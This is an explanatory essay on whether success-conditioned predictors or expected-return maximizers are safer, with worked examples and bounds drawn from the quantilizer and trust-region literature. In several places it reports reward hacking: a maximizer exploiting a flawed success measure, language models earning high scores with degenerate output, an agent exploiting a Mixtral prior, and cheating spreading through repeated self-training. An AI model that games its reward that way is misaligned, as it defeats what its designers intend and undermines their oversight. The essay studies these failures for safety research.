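# Whether success-conditioned predictors are safer or more reckless than expected-return maximizers

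## Two ways to turn a model into a decision-maker

A predictive model estimates the probabilities of different continuations, such as the next word of a document or the next move in a game. To get decisions from it, engineers add a rule that turns those probabilities into actions. A success-conditioned predictor works out which actions are usually taken in the cases that end well, and then takes those actions. An expected-return maximizer estimates the average result of each available action and takes the one with the best average. Maximizing expected return is the traditional aim of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

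Researchers disagree about whether success-conditioned predictors or expected-return maximizers are safer. Applying both decision rules to a single, ordinary choice makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

### One choice, two rules

Suppose a driver has to reach an airport before check-in closes and can take one of three roads. A model has learned from the records of many earlier trips. Most drivers took the motorway. A quarter took a lane with a level crossing, which is very quick when the barrier is up and very slow when a train is due. One in twenty took an old coast road, slow but dependable. With some illustrative numbers, the two rules give these results:

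| Road | Share of past drivers | Chance of arriving on time | Success-conditioned predictor | Expected-return maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 70% | 80% | 74% | 0% |
| Level crossing | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Coast road | 5% | 90% | 6% | 100% |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the last two columns are both policies. The return is the total reward collected over one run of a task, which here is 1 if the driver arrives on time and 0 otherwise. An action's expected return is its average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The behaviour prior is the distribution of actions the model learned to predict before any conditioning, here the share of past drivers who took each road.

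Conditioning means setting aside every case in which a stated event did not happen and reading the probabilities off what remains. Out of 1,000 past drivers, 755 arrived on time: 560 by the motorway, 150 over the crossing and 45 along the coast. The success-conditioned predictor picks roads in those proportions. In general, if $\pi_0(a)$ is the prior probability of action $a$, it plays $a$ with probability

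$$\pi_+(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,P(\text{success} \mid b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The bottom line is the base success rate, the probability that the behaviour prior alone meets the success condition (75.5% for the drivers). The maximizer's rule has no prior in it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

where $R$ is the return. Because the return in this example is either 1 or 0, its average is simply the chance of arriving on time, and both rules work from the same column of numbers. The whole difference comes from the prior. The maximizer sends every driver down the coast road and gets 90% of them there on time. The predictor mostly sends them where drivers already went, and its success rate creeps up from 75.5% to about 76.6%.

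Most tasks involve many choices in a row. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) extends the conditioned rule to these tasks. In each situation, the model plays each action as often as it occurred in that situation among the runs that eventually succeeded. The maximizer instead compares whole policies by the average return each would collect.

### Where conditioning on success came from

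Ordinary reinforcement learning methods learn to predict rewards and then search for actions with high predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a simplification that makes the reward an input instead. The system takes any stretch of its own history and trains a network to reproduce the actions in it, given the reward received and the time taken as a command. A single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. After training, an operator can issue a more ambitious command, such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time", and rely on the network to generalize. The companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), reported that an early version beat traditional methods on certain hard problems.

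Two years later, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did something similar with the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on logged runs written as sequences, in which each action follows the current state and the reward still to come. An operator prompts the trained model with a desired return. The model generates an action, a program subtracts the reward that action earned from the target, and the cycle repeats. On simulated movement tasks, scored so that 100 matches an expert, the method averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method of the time and 46.4 for plain imitation. Those tasks involve very little chance, though, which matters a lot for what follows.

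The most common form of the idea today is probably rejection-sampling fine-tuning of language models. Developers have a model answer each question many times, discard the answers a checker marks wrong, and train the model on the rest. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues call it a standard method for training language-model agents. The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected about 600,000 reasoning examples this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training methods, Alibaba used the same overall recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical tasks, was trained on about a million filtered examples.

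None of these systems uses only one of the two rules. DeepSeek-R1's developers ran reinforcement learning both before and after the filtering step, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into a final model. Arguments about either rule therefore apply only in part to real systems.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares the two methods directly by training the same small language model on the same counting problems each way. One version learned only from its correct answers. The other used a reinforcement learning method that samples eight answers to each question and shifts probability toward those that score above the group's average. Before this training, the model solved 67.3% of the test problems. Fine-tuning on successes left it between 66% and 70%, depending on the training questions, while reinforcement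 learning reached 74% to 79%. Repeating the filtering and fine-tuning three times, with new answers from the improved model each time, closed a little under a third of the gap with reinforcement learning on one set of questions.

The gap comes from what the fine-tuned network failed to learn from its successes, not from the decision rule itself. Once a model has chosen its words, its answer is right or wrong, with no outside chance involved. An exact predictor, conditioned on a correct answer to a question it can sometimes solve, would therefore answer correctly every time. The fine-tuned network is still less useful in practice, at least on the one type of problem and one small model tested, and a fair comparison of safety has to allow for that.

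*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this approach to robotics. It trains a robot policy on both good and bad attempts, with an extra input that marks whether an action was better than usual. The marker comes from an estimate of how much the action improves on the average result, so the method already differs from copying whatever happened to precede a success. When the robot is in use, the input is set to "better". Together with human corrections and repeated practice, this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. *Value as Memory* (2026) uses the same sort of condition.

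Finally, a user can condition a model without training it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a prompt as a condition, with the model predicting what would come next in a world where that text exists. Someone who opens a prompt with "The following proof won a major prize" is asking for what usually follows such words, which is excellent work. Hubinger and colleagues also count some kinds of fine-tuning as conditioning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the behaviour prior. They are less sure that models trained on human feedback still behave as predictors.

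### The hope and the worry

The hope that success-conditioned predictors are safer rests on their prior, the distribution of behaviour they learned from. Such a predictor never takes an action that had no chance of appearing in that behaviour, and it takes rare actions often only if success depends heavily on them. Russo proves that exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate, provided that "success" stands for what the designers really want. When the method fails, it hardly changes the original behaviour, which is a poor result but not a dangerous one. For example, if two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the conditioned policy plays them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and misses almost all of the possible gain. Reliance on the prior also limits what the method can achieve, as it does for quantilizers, systems that rank actions by expected utility and sample from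 the top fraction of a trusted distribution. Hubinger and colleagues argue that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level, or slightly better than human, work out of large language models.

Conditioning on success can make a predictor optimistic about luck, meaning that it acts as if chance events will turn out as they did in the successful cases. Suppose the driver's instruction changes from "arrive on time" to "arrive with half an hour to spare". Drivers manage that 2% of the time on the motorway and 1% on the coast road, but 50% over the level crossing, because the barrier is up half the time. Conditioned on the new outcome, the predictor chooses the crossing on about 90% of trips. It now reaches the airport on time on only 62% of trips, worse than the drivers it learned from. It picks the road that successful drivers took, but it can't ensure that the barrier will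 be up, as it was for them. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, raised the problem for self-driving cars, where such a model tends to act as if other road users will cooperate. Schmidhuber had anticipated it in the original proposal and suggested commanding an expected reward instead of an observed one, so that a few lucky experiences would not mislead the system.

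Russo's guarantee is consistent with the level crossing example. The guarantee applies when the success condition matches the real goal, and having half an hour to spare was not the real goal. How often designers will be able to state a matching condition is a separate question.

### Four things "safe" can mean

People use "safer" in at least four senses when comparing these designs, and which design is safer can depend on the sense.

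The most literal sense of safety is staying near known behaviour. A policy is safe in this sense if it seldom takes actions that were rare under the behaviour prior, because people have some experience of what common actions lead to. The maximizer in the table does badly by this measure. It sends all its drivers down a road that one in twenty used before, based on an estimate from relatively few trips. However, staying near the prior is only as good as the prior itself, so a model that learned from reckless drivers will stay close to reckless driving.

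Avoiding gambles is different from avoiding unfamiliar actions, because it depends on the spread of possible results. The coast road is the safe choice in this sense, and the maximizer takes it, while the predictor conditioned on having half an hour to spare takes the familiar but riskier road over the level crossing. Maximizers are not cautious by nature, however. A system that maximizes only the average return is indifferent between a certain 5 and a coin toss for 0 or 10, and it will take the toss if the prize rises to 11.

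Safety also depends on not exploiting a flawed measure of success. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they supply a proxy that may differ from it. Suppose a phone records an arrival whenever it comes within a mile of the terminal, so that parking at a nearby hotel counts. If that is the surest way to trigger the record, a maximizer with the hotel among its options will choose it every time. A success-conditioned predictor will choose it only in proportion to how often it appears among the recorded arrivals. Hubinger and colleagues give a more serious example: a system that picks whichever action is predicted to lead to the most happy people may bring about a world in which people merely look happy on camera. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an everyday form of this problem, usually called reward hacking, in language models, where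 a policy without a KL penalty exploits errors in a learned reward measure and earns high scores with degenerate output.

The remaining meaning of "safer" is not imitating a dangerous agent, which is a problem for predictors but not for maximizers. A large language model has learned from text by many authors, and it can serve as a simulator, a predictive model that can imitate many agents and situations depending on its prompt. Conditioning it on an outcome also gives it evidence about who produced that outcome. If the few drivers who ever reached the airport in twenty minutes did so by running red lights, then asking for a twenty-minute trip is asking for a driver who runs red lights. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model asked for sufficiently impressive work may similarly predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without its users realizing it. A maximizer doesn't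 imitate anyone, though it can be a dangerous agent itself.

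## How the prior limits what conditioning can do

A success-conditioned predictor can only reweight behaviours that its prior already contains, and the base success rate determines how strongly it can do so. The predictor has to stay close to a prior that often succeeds, but if the prior almost never succeeds, it can shift most of its weight to almost any of those behaviours.

### A ceiling on every action

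Conditioning multiplies the prior probability of each action by $P(\text{success} \mid a)/r$, where $r$ is the base success rate. No probability exceeds 1, so

$$\pi_+(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid a)}{r} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_0(a)}{r}$$

Conditioning makes no action more than $1/r$ times as likely as it was under the prior. The airport drivers arrive on time on 75.5% of trips, so $r = 0.755$ and the limit is a factor of 1.32. The coast road gains the most from conditioning, but its share grows by a factor of only 1.19, from 5% to 6%.

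Expected harm obeys the same ceiling. Let $c(a)$ be the average harm that follows action $a$, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over the actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

The ceiling holds whatever harm $c$ measures, including crashes, lost money or damage that the designers never thought of. The harm is averaged over both good and bad luck, so the ceiling holds even for a predictor that is optimistic about luck. For example, the instruction to reach the airport with half an hour to spare sends 90% of trips over the level crossing. Its base success rate is about 14%, so harm could grow by a factor of up to 7.2. If the harm is missing check-in, it rises from 24.5% of trips to 38%, a factor of about 1.5, which is bad but well below the ceiling.

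KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new policy. Every ratio is at most $1/r$, so the average can't exceed $\log(1/r)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_+(a)\log\frac{\pi_+(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{r}$$

Logarithms to base 2 give results in bits, and each bit halves the range of possibilities. The table applies these formulas to three base success rates, along with a harmful action that occurs once in a million runs under the prior.

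| Base success rate | Most that any action or expected harm can grow | Largest KL divergence | Highest possible rate of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 bit | 2 in a million |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion times | 29.9 bits | Every run |

In the last row the formula gives 1,000, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is strong when a designer asks for a result that occurs half the time under the prior, but there is practically no guarantee when the result is one that people almost never achieve. This is awkward because people would most like a powerful AI's help with the hardest tasks.

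However, the ceiling is a worst case that a harmful action reaches only if it always succeeds. Asking a language model for a sonnet about lighthouses with fourteen given rhymes conditions on a very rare event, but there is no particular reason for the sonnet to be dangerous. Ryan Carey observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that the guarantees for prompted language models are very weak because they depend on the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Even if each word had a one in ten chance, a twenty-word prompt would have a probability of one in $10^{20}$. The ceiling therefore gives no useful assurance in ordinary use of language models, and whatever safety they have must come from what usually follows such prompts.

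A maximizer has no such ceiling at any success rate. It plays its chosen action with probability 1, however rare that action used to be, so the growth factor is $1/\pi_0(a^*)$. The coast road goes from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20, and a road that one driver in a million used to take could go up by a factor of a million. If the action has zero prior probability, the KL divergence from the prior is infinite. A maximizer won't necessarily do harm, but if a wrong estimate leads it to choose a bad action, the prior does not limit that action's probability.

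The ceiling applies to a single choice, or to a whole plan that the system picks at once. A system that conditions again after every step can exceed it over many steps.

### Selecting good actions or good outcomes

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying people and maximizing. *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the work, illustrates the problem with maximizing through the example of a system that is used to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

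A quantilizer samples from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It keeps the actions with the highest expected utility until they make up a fraction $q$ of that distribution, then picks among them in proportion to their original weights. With $q = 1$, it copies the trusted distribution. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions a human might take.

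Every action the quantilizer keeps becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can grow at most $1/q$-fold, or 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the task is to reduce cancer rates, for example, a badly specified utility function might give a high rank to a plan that does so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. Few people would ever try this, so a quantilizer seldom will either. MIRI also contrasts quantilizers with satisficers, which accept any result above some threshold. A satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximizer to do the job, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do that as long as building maximizers is unusual under the trusted distribution.

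Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is optimal when designers trust a distribution to do tolerably little harm on average, have no idea which actions cause the harm, and want a guarantee that expected harm will grow at most $1/q$-fold whichever actions cause it. No system that provides this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Since all the harm could come from any single action, the system must give each action at most $1/q$ times its probability under the trusted distribution. The best policy within these limits is a quantilizer, which raises the best action to its maximum allowed probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

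A success-conditioned predictor therefore usually succeeds less often than its ceiling allows. It obeys the same ceiling as a quantilizer with $q = r$, and that quantilizer does at least as well. For the drivers who only want to be on time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.755$ takes the motorway on 93% of trips, the coast road on nearly 7% and the crossing on fewer than 1%. It arrives on time on 80.5% of trips, compared with 76.6% for the predictor.

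*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the guarantee's conditions by splitting true performance into the reward the system observes and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only subtract, and human demonstrators lose at most $k$ to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$. If the hidden part can add or subtract without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrators' average might conceal large benefits that offset large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey also shows that the possible loss is unlimited for any system that has some chance of taking actions outside the demonstrations, as a maximizer does.

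A quantilizer looks more efficient than a success-conditioned predictor, but the deeper difference is in what each one selects. A quantilizer selects actions with good average results, while a success-conditioned predictor selects good outcomes and then copies whatever actions came before them.

The drivers who arrive with half an hour to spare are the best 14% by result, and a predictor that imitates them mostly takes the level crossing. A quantilizer that also keeps 14% of the prior, but ranks the roads by their chance of getting a driver there on time, never takes the crossing, which ranks last at 60%. It uses the motorway for 64% of trips and the coast road for 36%. About 84% of its drivers are on time, compared with 62% of the predictor's. The same 7.2-fold ceiling applies to both systems, but the quantilizer does better because it averages over the possible states of the trains and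 barriers before it selects a road.

Conditioning a model on a reward in the top 5% implements a quantilizer when the action determines the result, as when a program scores a finished text. When chance also affects the result, the top 5% of results will include some bad actions that happened to turn out well. Discussions often blur this distinction. For example, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) describes this kind of conditioning as a way to implement a quantilizer.

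A quantilizer is fairly easy to build in principle. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a beginner's introduction, suggests sampling many answers from a trusted policy, using a reward model to estimate the cut-off, and rejecting every answer below it. Drawing $N$ answers and keeping the best is simpler and almost as good. Another commenter, whose children earn points for trying new foods, reports frequent arguments over which trivial changes make an old food count as new. The concern was that a clever system could similarly pad its options with thousands of variations on one dangerous plan. The reply was that the system doesn't control which options it is given, because they come from a model of what trusted people do.

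A more sceptical argument is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer that can output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. If $q = 1/1024$, the limit is 10 bits. In a long list of strategies sampled from the trusted distribution, roughly one in 1,024 will be in the top $1/1024$, so an optimizer can match the quantilizer by naming a position on the list, which takes about 10 bits. The converse holds if the trusted distribution consists of random computer code. Any strategy that takes 10 bits to write down then makes up about $1/1024$ of the distribution, so a quantilizer should do about as well as the best such strategy. The two designs are therefore equivalent up to a fixed number of extra bits. Safety researchers already doubt that restricting a superintelligence's output would make it safe, so on this argument they should doubt quantilizers too.

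This conclusion seems too quick. The effect of 10 bits of selection depends on the options, and picking one of 1,024 things a careful person might do is very different from picking one of 1,024 random programs. The count is still useful, because a success-conditioned predictor's KL divergence has the same form of limit, $\log_2(1/r)$ bits, and 30 bits is enough to single out one plan in a billion.

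### How far the policy actually moves

The $1/r$ ceiling limits how far conditioning can move a policy. Russo determined how far it actually does by showing that success conditioning is a trust-region method. Trust-region methods make the largest improvement they can while keeping the new policy within a set distance of the old one. They need this limit because they evaluate the new policy using data from the old one, which becomes a poor guide as the two policies diverge.

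In Russo's theorem, exact success conditioning maximizes a first-order estimate of improvement, meaning the gain from choosing better actions in the situations that the old policy already visits. The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities, weighted by the prior. It simplifies to

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)} - 1$$

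In most trust-region methods an engineer chooses the permitted distance. Here the data fix it, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. Write $Q(a)$ for the chance of success after action $a$, and $V$ for the average of $Q$ under the prior, which for a single choice is just $r$. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(a)]}{V^2}$$

Action-influence is large when success depends heavily on which action is drawn from the prior. It is zero when every action succeeds equally often, or when the prior assigns all its probability to one action.

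Russo's main identity is that the relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. For a single choice, conditioning multiplies each action's probability by $Q(a)/V$, a relative change of $(Q(a) - V)/V$. The average square of that change is the chi-squared divergence, and it equals the action-influence $\mathcal{I}$. The new success rate is the average of $Q(a)^2/V$ under the prior, which exceeds $V$ by $\mathrm{Var}[Q]/V$. Dividing this gain by $V$ also gives $\mathcal{I}$. In longer tasks, the identity holds in every situation for the gain from changing the policy only there, and the total gain from changing it everywhere is at least as large.

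The two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time come from Russo's example of a two-armed bandit (a gambling machine with two levers). Each success rate differs from the average by 1% of the average, so the action-influence is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Conditioning therefore raises the success rate by that fraction, from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. The policy also barely changes. A developer could see this by comparing the old and new models, without running new trials, so Russo recommends the comparison as a diagnostic.

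Like Russo's guarantee, the identity assumes that the success condition is the real goal, but conditioning on a very high return can make that assumption false.

The choice of chi-squared divergence matters most for rare actions. Suppose the prior assigns 49% probability to each of two common actions and 2% to a rare one. Moving all the probability to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.04, while moving it all to the rare action gives 49. The corresponding KL divergences are 1.03 bits and 5.6 bits. Both measures penalize the move to the rare action more heavily, but the difference is much larger with chi-squared.

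Russo proves the general version. If the divergence between the new policy and the prior is capped, the highest probability the new policy can give an action with prior probability $\delta$ falls in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$ under chi-squared as $\delta$ shrinks, but in proportion to the much slower $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. With a cap of 1 (in natural logarithms for KL), a one-in-a-million action can reach about 0.1% under chi-squared and nearly 10% under KL. A one-in-a-trillion action can reach only one in a million under chi-squared, but still about 4% under KL.

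Success conditioning differs in this way from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the probability of each course of action by the exponential of its reward, so a high enough reward can make almost any rare course of action likely. Marks considers this version much closer to an optimizer and is more nervous about its safety.

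However, Russo's comparison holds the budget fixed, whereas success conditioning's budget is the action-influence, which varies and can be as large as $1/r - 1$. Suppose only one action works, it always works, and its prior probability is one in a million. Then $r$ is one in a million, the action-influence is 999,999, and the conditioned policy takes the action every time. Conditioning is conservative in the sense that it moves only as far from the prior as the improvement justifies, but it will still choose an extreme action if nothing else works.

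### Whether the prior deserves trust

All of these limits are only as good as the prior, and Marks gives the most intuitive argument that a prior learned from people might be fairly safe. Adjusting an image until a cat-recognition program is as confident as possible produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. By contrast, a model that has learned what captioned pictures look like produces a normal picture of a cat when given the caption "cat". Marks expects something similar when a system acts on the world. Maximizing a formula would produce a strange world that happens to score well, whereas people want a normal world that scores well.

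Human behaviour reflects values that nobody wrote into the objective. If the people in the training data never knock over a vase, a model of their behaviour is unlikely to knock one over, whatever reward it is conditioned on. The model also learns from records before it acts, so it doesn't have to break vases to learn that it shouldn't. Marks presented these points as sketches of arguments and wanted experiments to test them. Marks also acknowledges an obvious gap in them, which is that the model may encounter situations its training data didn't cover. One commenter pointed out that a robot that strays closer to the vase than any human did may then behave erratically.

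In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about that gap. Designers trust a group of people but have only a model that learned from them. A sensible model is uncertain what those people would do in a new situation, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. A policy can therefore be close to a model that imitates the people well and still be infinitely far from the people in KL divergence.

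The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes reward under a KL constraint. Strategies for getting nearly maximal reward tend to have short descriptions, and an ideal learner that favours simple explanations is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. So the agent can wait for something unprecedented to happen and then pursue only reward, while diverging little from the learner's predictions in KL terms. The size of that divergence doesn't depend on how careful the people the learner imitates were. More training data barely helps, since simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with Mixtral, a language model, as the prior. The agent exploited the model's failure to rule out simple behaviour, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet has a practical way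 to build one.

A success-conditioned predictor also has part of this problem. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million probability to some behaviour that the people would never show. An agent with a KL allowance of 20 bits can adopt that behaviour completely. A predictor with a base success rate of 1% can raise the behaviour's probability to at most one in 10,000, which is much better. But if the behaviour always succeeds, and all other behaviour succeeds only once in a million runs, the predictor will show it about half the time.

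In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn, who later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. The best of many samples might be the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, but it might also be an invention that makes engineered pandemics easier. The stronger the selection, the less our experience of ordinary people applies.

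Gaining this power also takes a lot of computation. Selecting the top fraction $q$ takes about $1/q$ samples and gains only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so a thousand samples yield about 10 bits and a million yield about 20. Jermyn suspects that training a bigger model would be a better use of that computation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as an inefficient way to improve safety because they restrict all of a system's planning.

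One commenter replied that Jermyn was making the wrong comparison, because quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on generative models, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limited this claim to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. For the choice between a success-conditioned predictor and a maximizer, the reply seems right. If people manage a task once in a hundred attempts, conditioning on success can multiply the prior's expected harm by at most 100, while a maximizer has no such bound. Jermyn's trade-off is a good reason not to ask a predictor for too much, but it isn't a reason to prefer the maximizer. The trade-off matters more when the prior almost never succeeds, because the bound on the predictor's harm is then too large to be useful.

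The same commenter thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering. Another warned that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee requires only that the average harm under the prior be finite. But if a single rare action could be unboundedly bad, no amount of experience with the prior would establish that average, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

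Marks suggested avoiding the trade-off by asking for only moderately good results, such as the top 5%, and adding the system's own attempts to its training data so that the standard gradually rises. Marks argued that bad behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice. If one of the last 10,000 attempts got a huge reward by cheating, it would be only one of the 500 in the top 5%, so the model would still rarely cheat. A critic objected that a single extremely high reward could change the model's overall expectation of what high-reward attempts look like.

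Even on Marks's assumptions, cheating may spread quickly. Each time new attempts replace the old ones, cheating can become up to 20 times as common. At that rate, it would go from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 500, then one in 25, then four in five. Keeping half of the data human, as Marks suggests, would slow the early growth to tenfold per round. Jermyn wasn't reassured even by gradual improvement, and thought it entirely plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

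## How conditioning on outcomes creates an appetite for risk

The base success rate limits how far conditioning can move a policy. Whether the policy moves toward caution or toward gambling depends on which outcomes count as success. Two designers can start from the same behaviour prior, condition on different outcomes, and end up with one predictor that avoids a gamble and another that always takes it.

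### Success works as a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and its shape describes an attitude to risk. A person with a concave function, where each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, will prefer a certain £50 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing. A person with a convex function, where each extra pound adds more, will prefer the toss. If the function is a straight line, the person will be indifferent between the two options.

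A success condition supplies a function of this kind, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way. Let $U(x)$ be the probability that a run counts as a success when its return is $x$. If the action affects success only through the return, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid a) = \sum_x P(R = x \mid a)\,U(x) = \mathbb{E}[U(R) \mid a]$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of action $a$. A success-conditioned predictor therefore chooses each action with probability proportional to its prior probability times its expected utility. The rule for labelling successes is the utility function.

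Economists reached the same identity starting from expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that a lottery's expected utility equals the probability that the lottery does at least as well as an independent random benchmark. After rescaling, any bounded and increasing utility function runs from 0 to 1, as a cumulative probability does, so $U(x)$ can be read as the probability that the benchmark is at most $x$. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended this to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. They proved that an observer cannot tell whether an agent that obeys the axioms is maximizing expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target.

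Benchmarks make attitudes to risk easier to understand. If low benchmarks are the most likely, utility is concave and the agent is cautious. If the benchmark clusters around a person's present wealth, utility is S-shaped, so the person gambles to avoid losses but avoids risking gains. People often behave this way in experiments.

A fixed threshold is an extreme S-shaped utility curve, because utility jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. All outcomes below the threshold are equally bad, and all outcomes that meet it are equally good. An ice hockey team that is one goal behind with a minute left will replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two is no worse than losing by one. The same team would not do this if it were a goal ahead. So a threshold produces caution when some safe action meets it, and gambling when none does.

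The predictor only partly matches expected utility theory, because it selects each action with probability proportional to its expected utility, whereas a maximizer always takes the action with the highest. Adding a positive constant to every utility doesn't change a maximizer's choice, but it makes the predictor less selective by moving the ratios between the actions' expected utilities closer to 1.

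The identity also requires the benchmark to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two share portfolios that earn the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. That return may be a success when inflation is low and a failure when it is high, so a single utility function over nominal returns is not enough. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world and averaging the chances of meeting them.

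### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose the behaviour prior is split equally between two actions. "Safe" always returns 1. "Gamble" returns 10 with probability 0.05 and −1 otherwise, so its average return is $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 1 = -0.45$. The table shows the gamble's share of choices under several rules, first with these returns and then with the 10 replaced by 100, which raises the gamble's average return to 4.05.

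| Rule | Gamble's share, jackpot 10 | Average return | Gamble's share, jackpot 100 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prior | 50% | 0.28 | 50% | 2.53 |
| Condition on a return of at least 1 | 4.8% | 0.93 | 4.8% | 1.15 |
| Condition on a return of at least 5 | 100% | −0.45 | 100% | 4.05 |
| Condition on success labels drawn in proportion to rescaled return | 22% | 0.69 | 72% | 3.18 |
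| Weight by exp(return) | 99.8% | −0.45 | 100% | 4.05 |
| Maximizer with a KL penalty of strength 1 | 19% | 0.72 | 95% | 3.91 |
| Plain expected-return maximizer | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.05 |

If success means a return of at least 1, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds 5% of the time, so the gamble's share of successes is $0.05/1.05$, or 4.8%. If success means a return of at least 5, the safe action never succeeds. Every success in the data is then a winning gamble, so the predictor always gambles, although it will lose 95% of the time.

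For the proportional labels, the designer rescales returns so that −1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, and each run counts as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The safe action then succeeds $2/11$ of the time, or 18%, and the gamble 5% of the time, so the predictor gambles 22% of the time. Because this utility function is linear, the 22% comes from choosing actions in proportion to their success rates, not from an appetite for risk. It is still a big improvement on the prior's 50%. If the designer had set the bottom of the scale at −10 instead of −1, the predictor would have gambled 46% of the time.

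None of these rules is cautious or reckless in every situation. With the larger jackpot, the plain maximizer gambles every time and loses 95% of the time, while the predictor conditioned on a return of at least 1 hardly ever gambles. The predictor is now much safer in the sense of avoiding gambles. But its average return is 1.15, less than half of what the unconditioned prior earns, because a return of 100 satisfies its condition no better than a return of 1.

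Under a threshold, all failures also count the same, however bad they are. Suppose the jackpot is 10 again but the gamble loses 1,000 instead of 1. Its average return is now about −950, and neither maximizer would take it. The shares for both thresholds don't change, and weighting by exp(return) still gives the gamble 99.8%. This seems more worrying than a preference for jackpots, because safety researchers tend to be concerned with cases where the worst outcome is very bad.

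A cautious prior may not prevent gambling. Even if only 1% of past behaviour had been gambling, a predictor conditioned on a return of at least 5 would always gamble, and one using exponential weighting would gamble 80% of the time. The maximizer with a KL penalty would gamble about 0.2% of the time.

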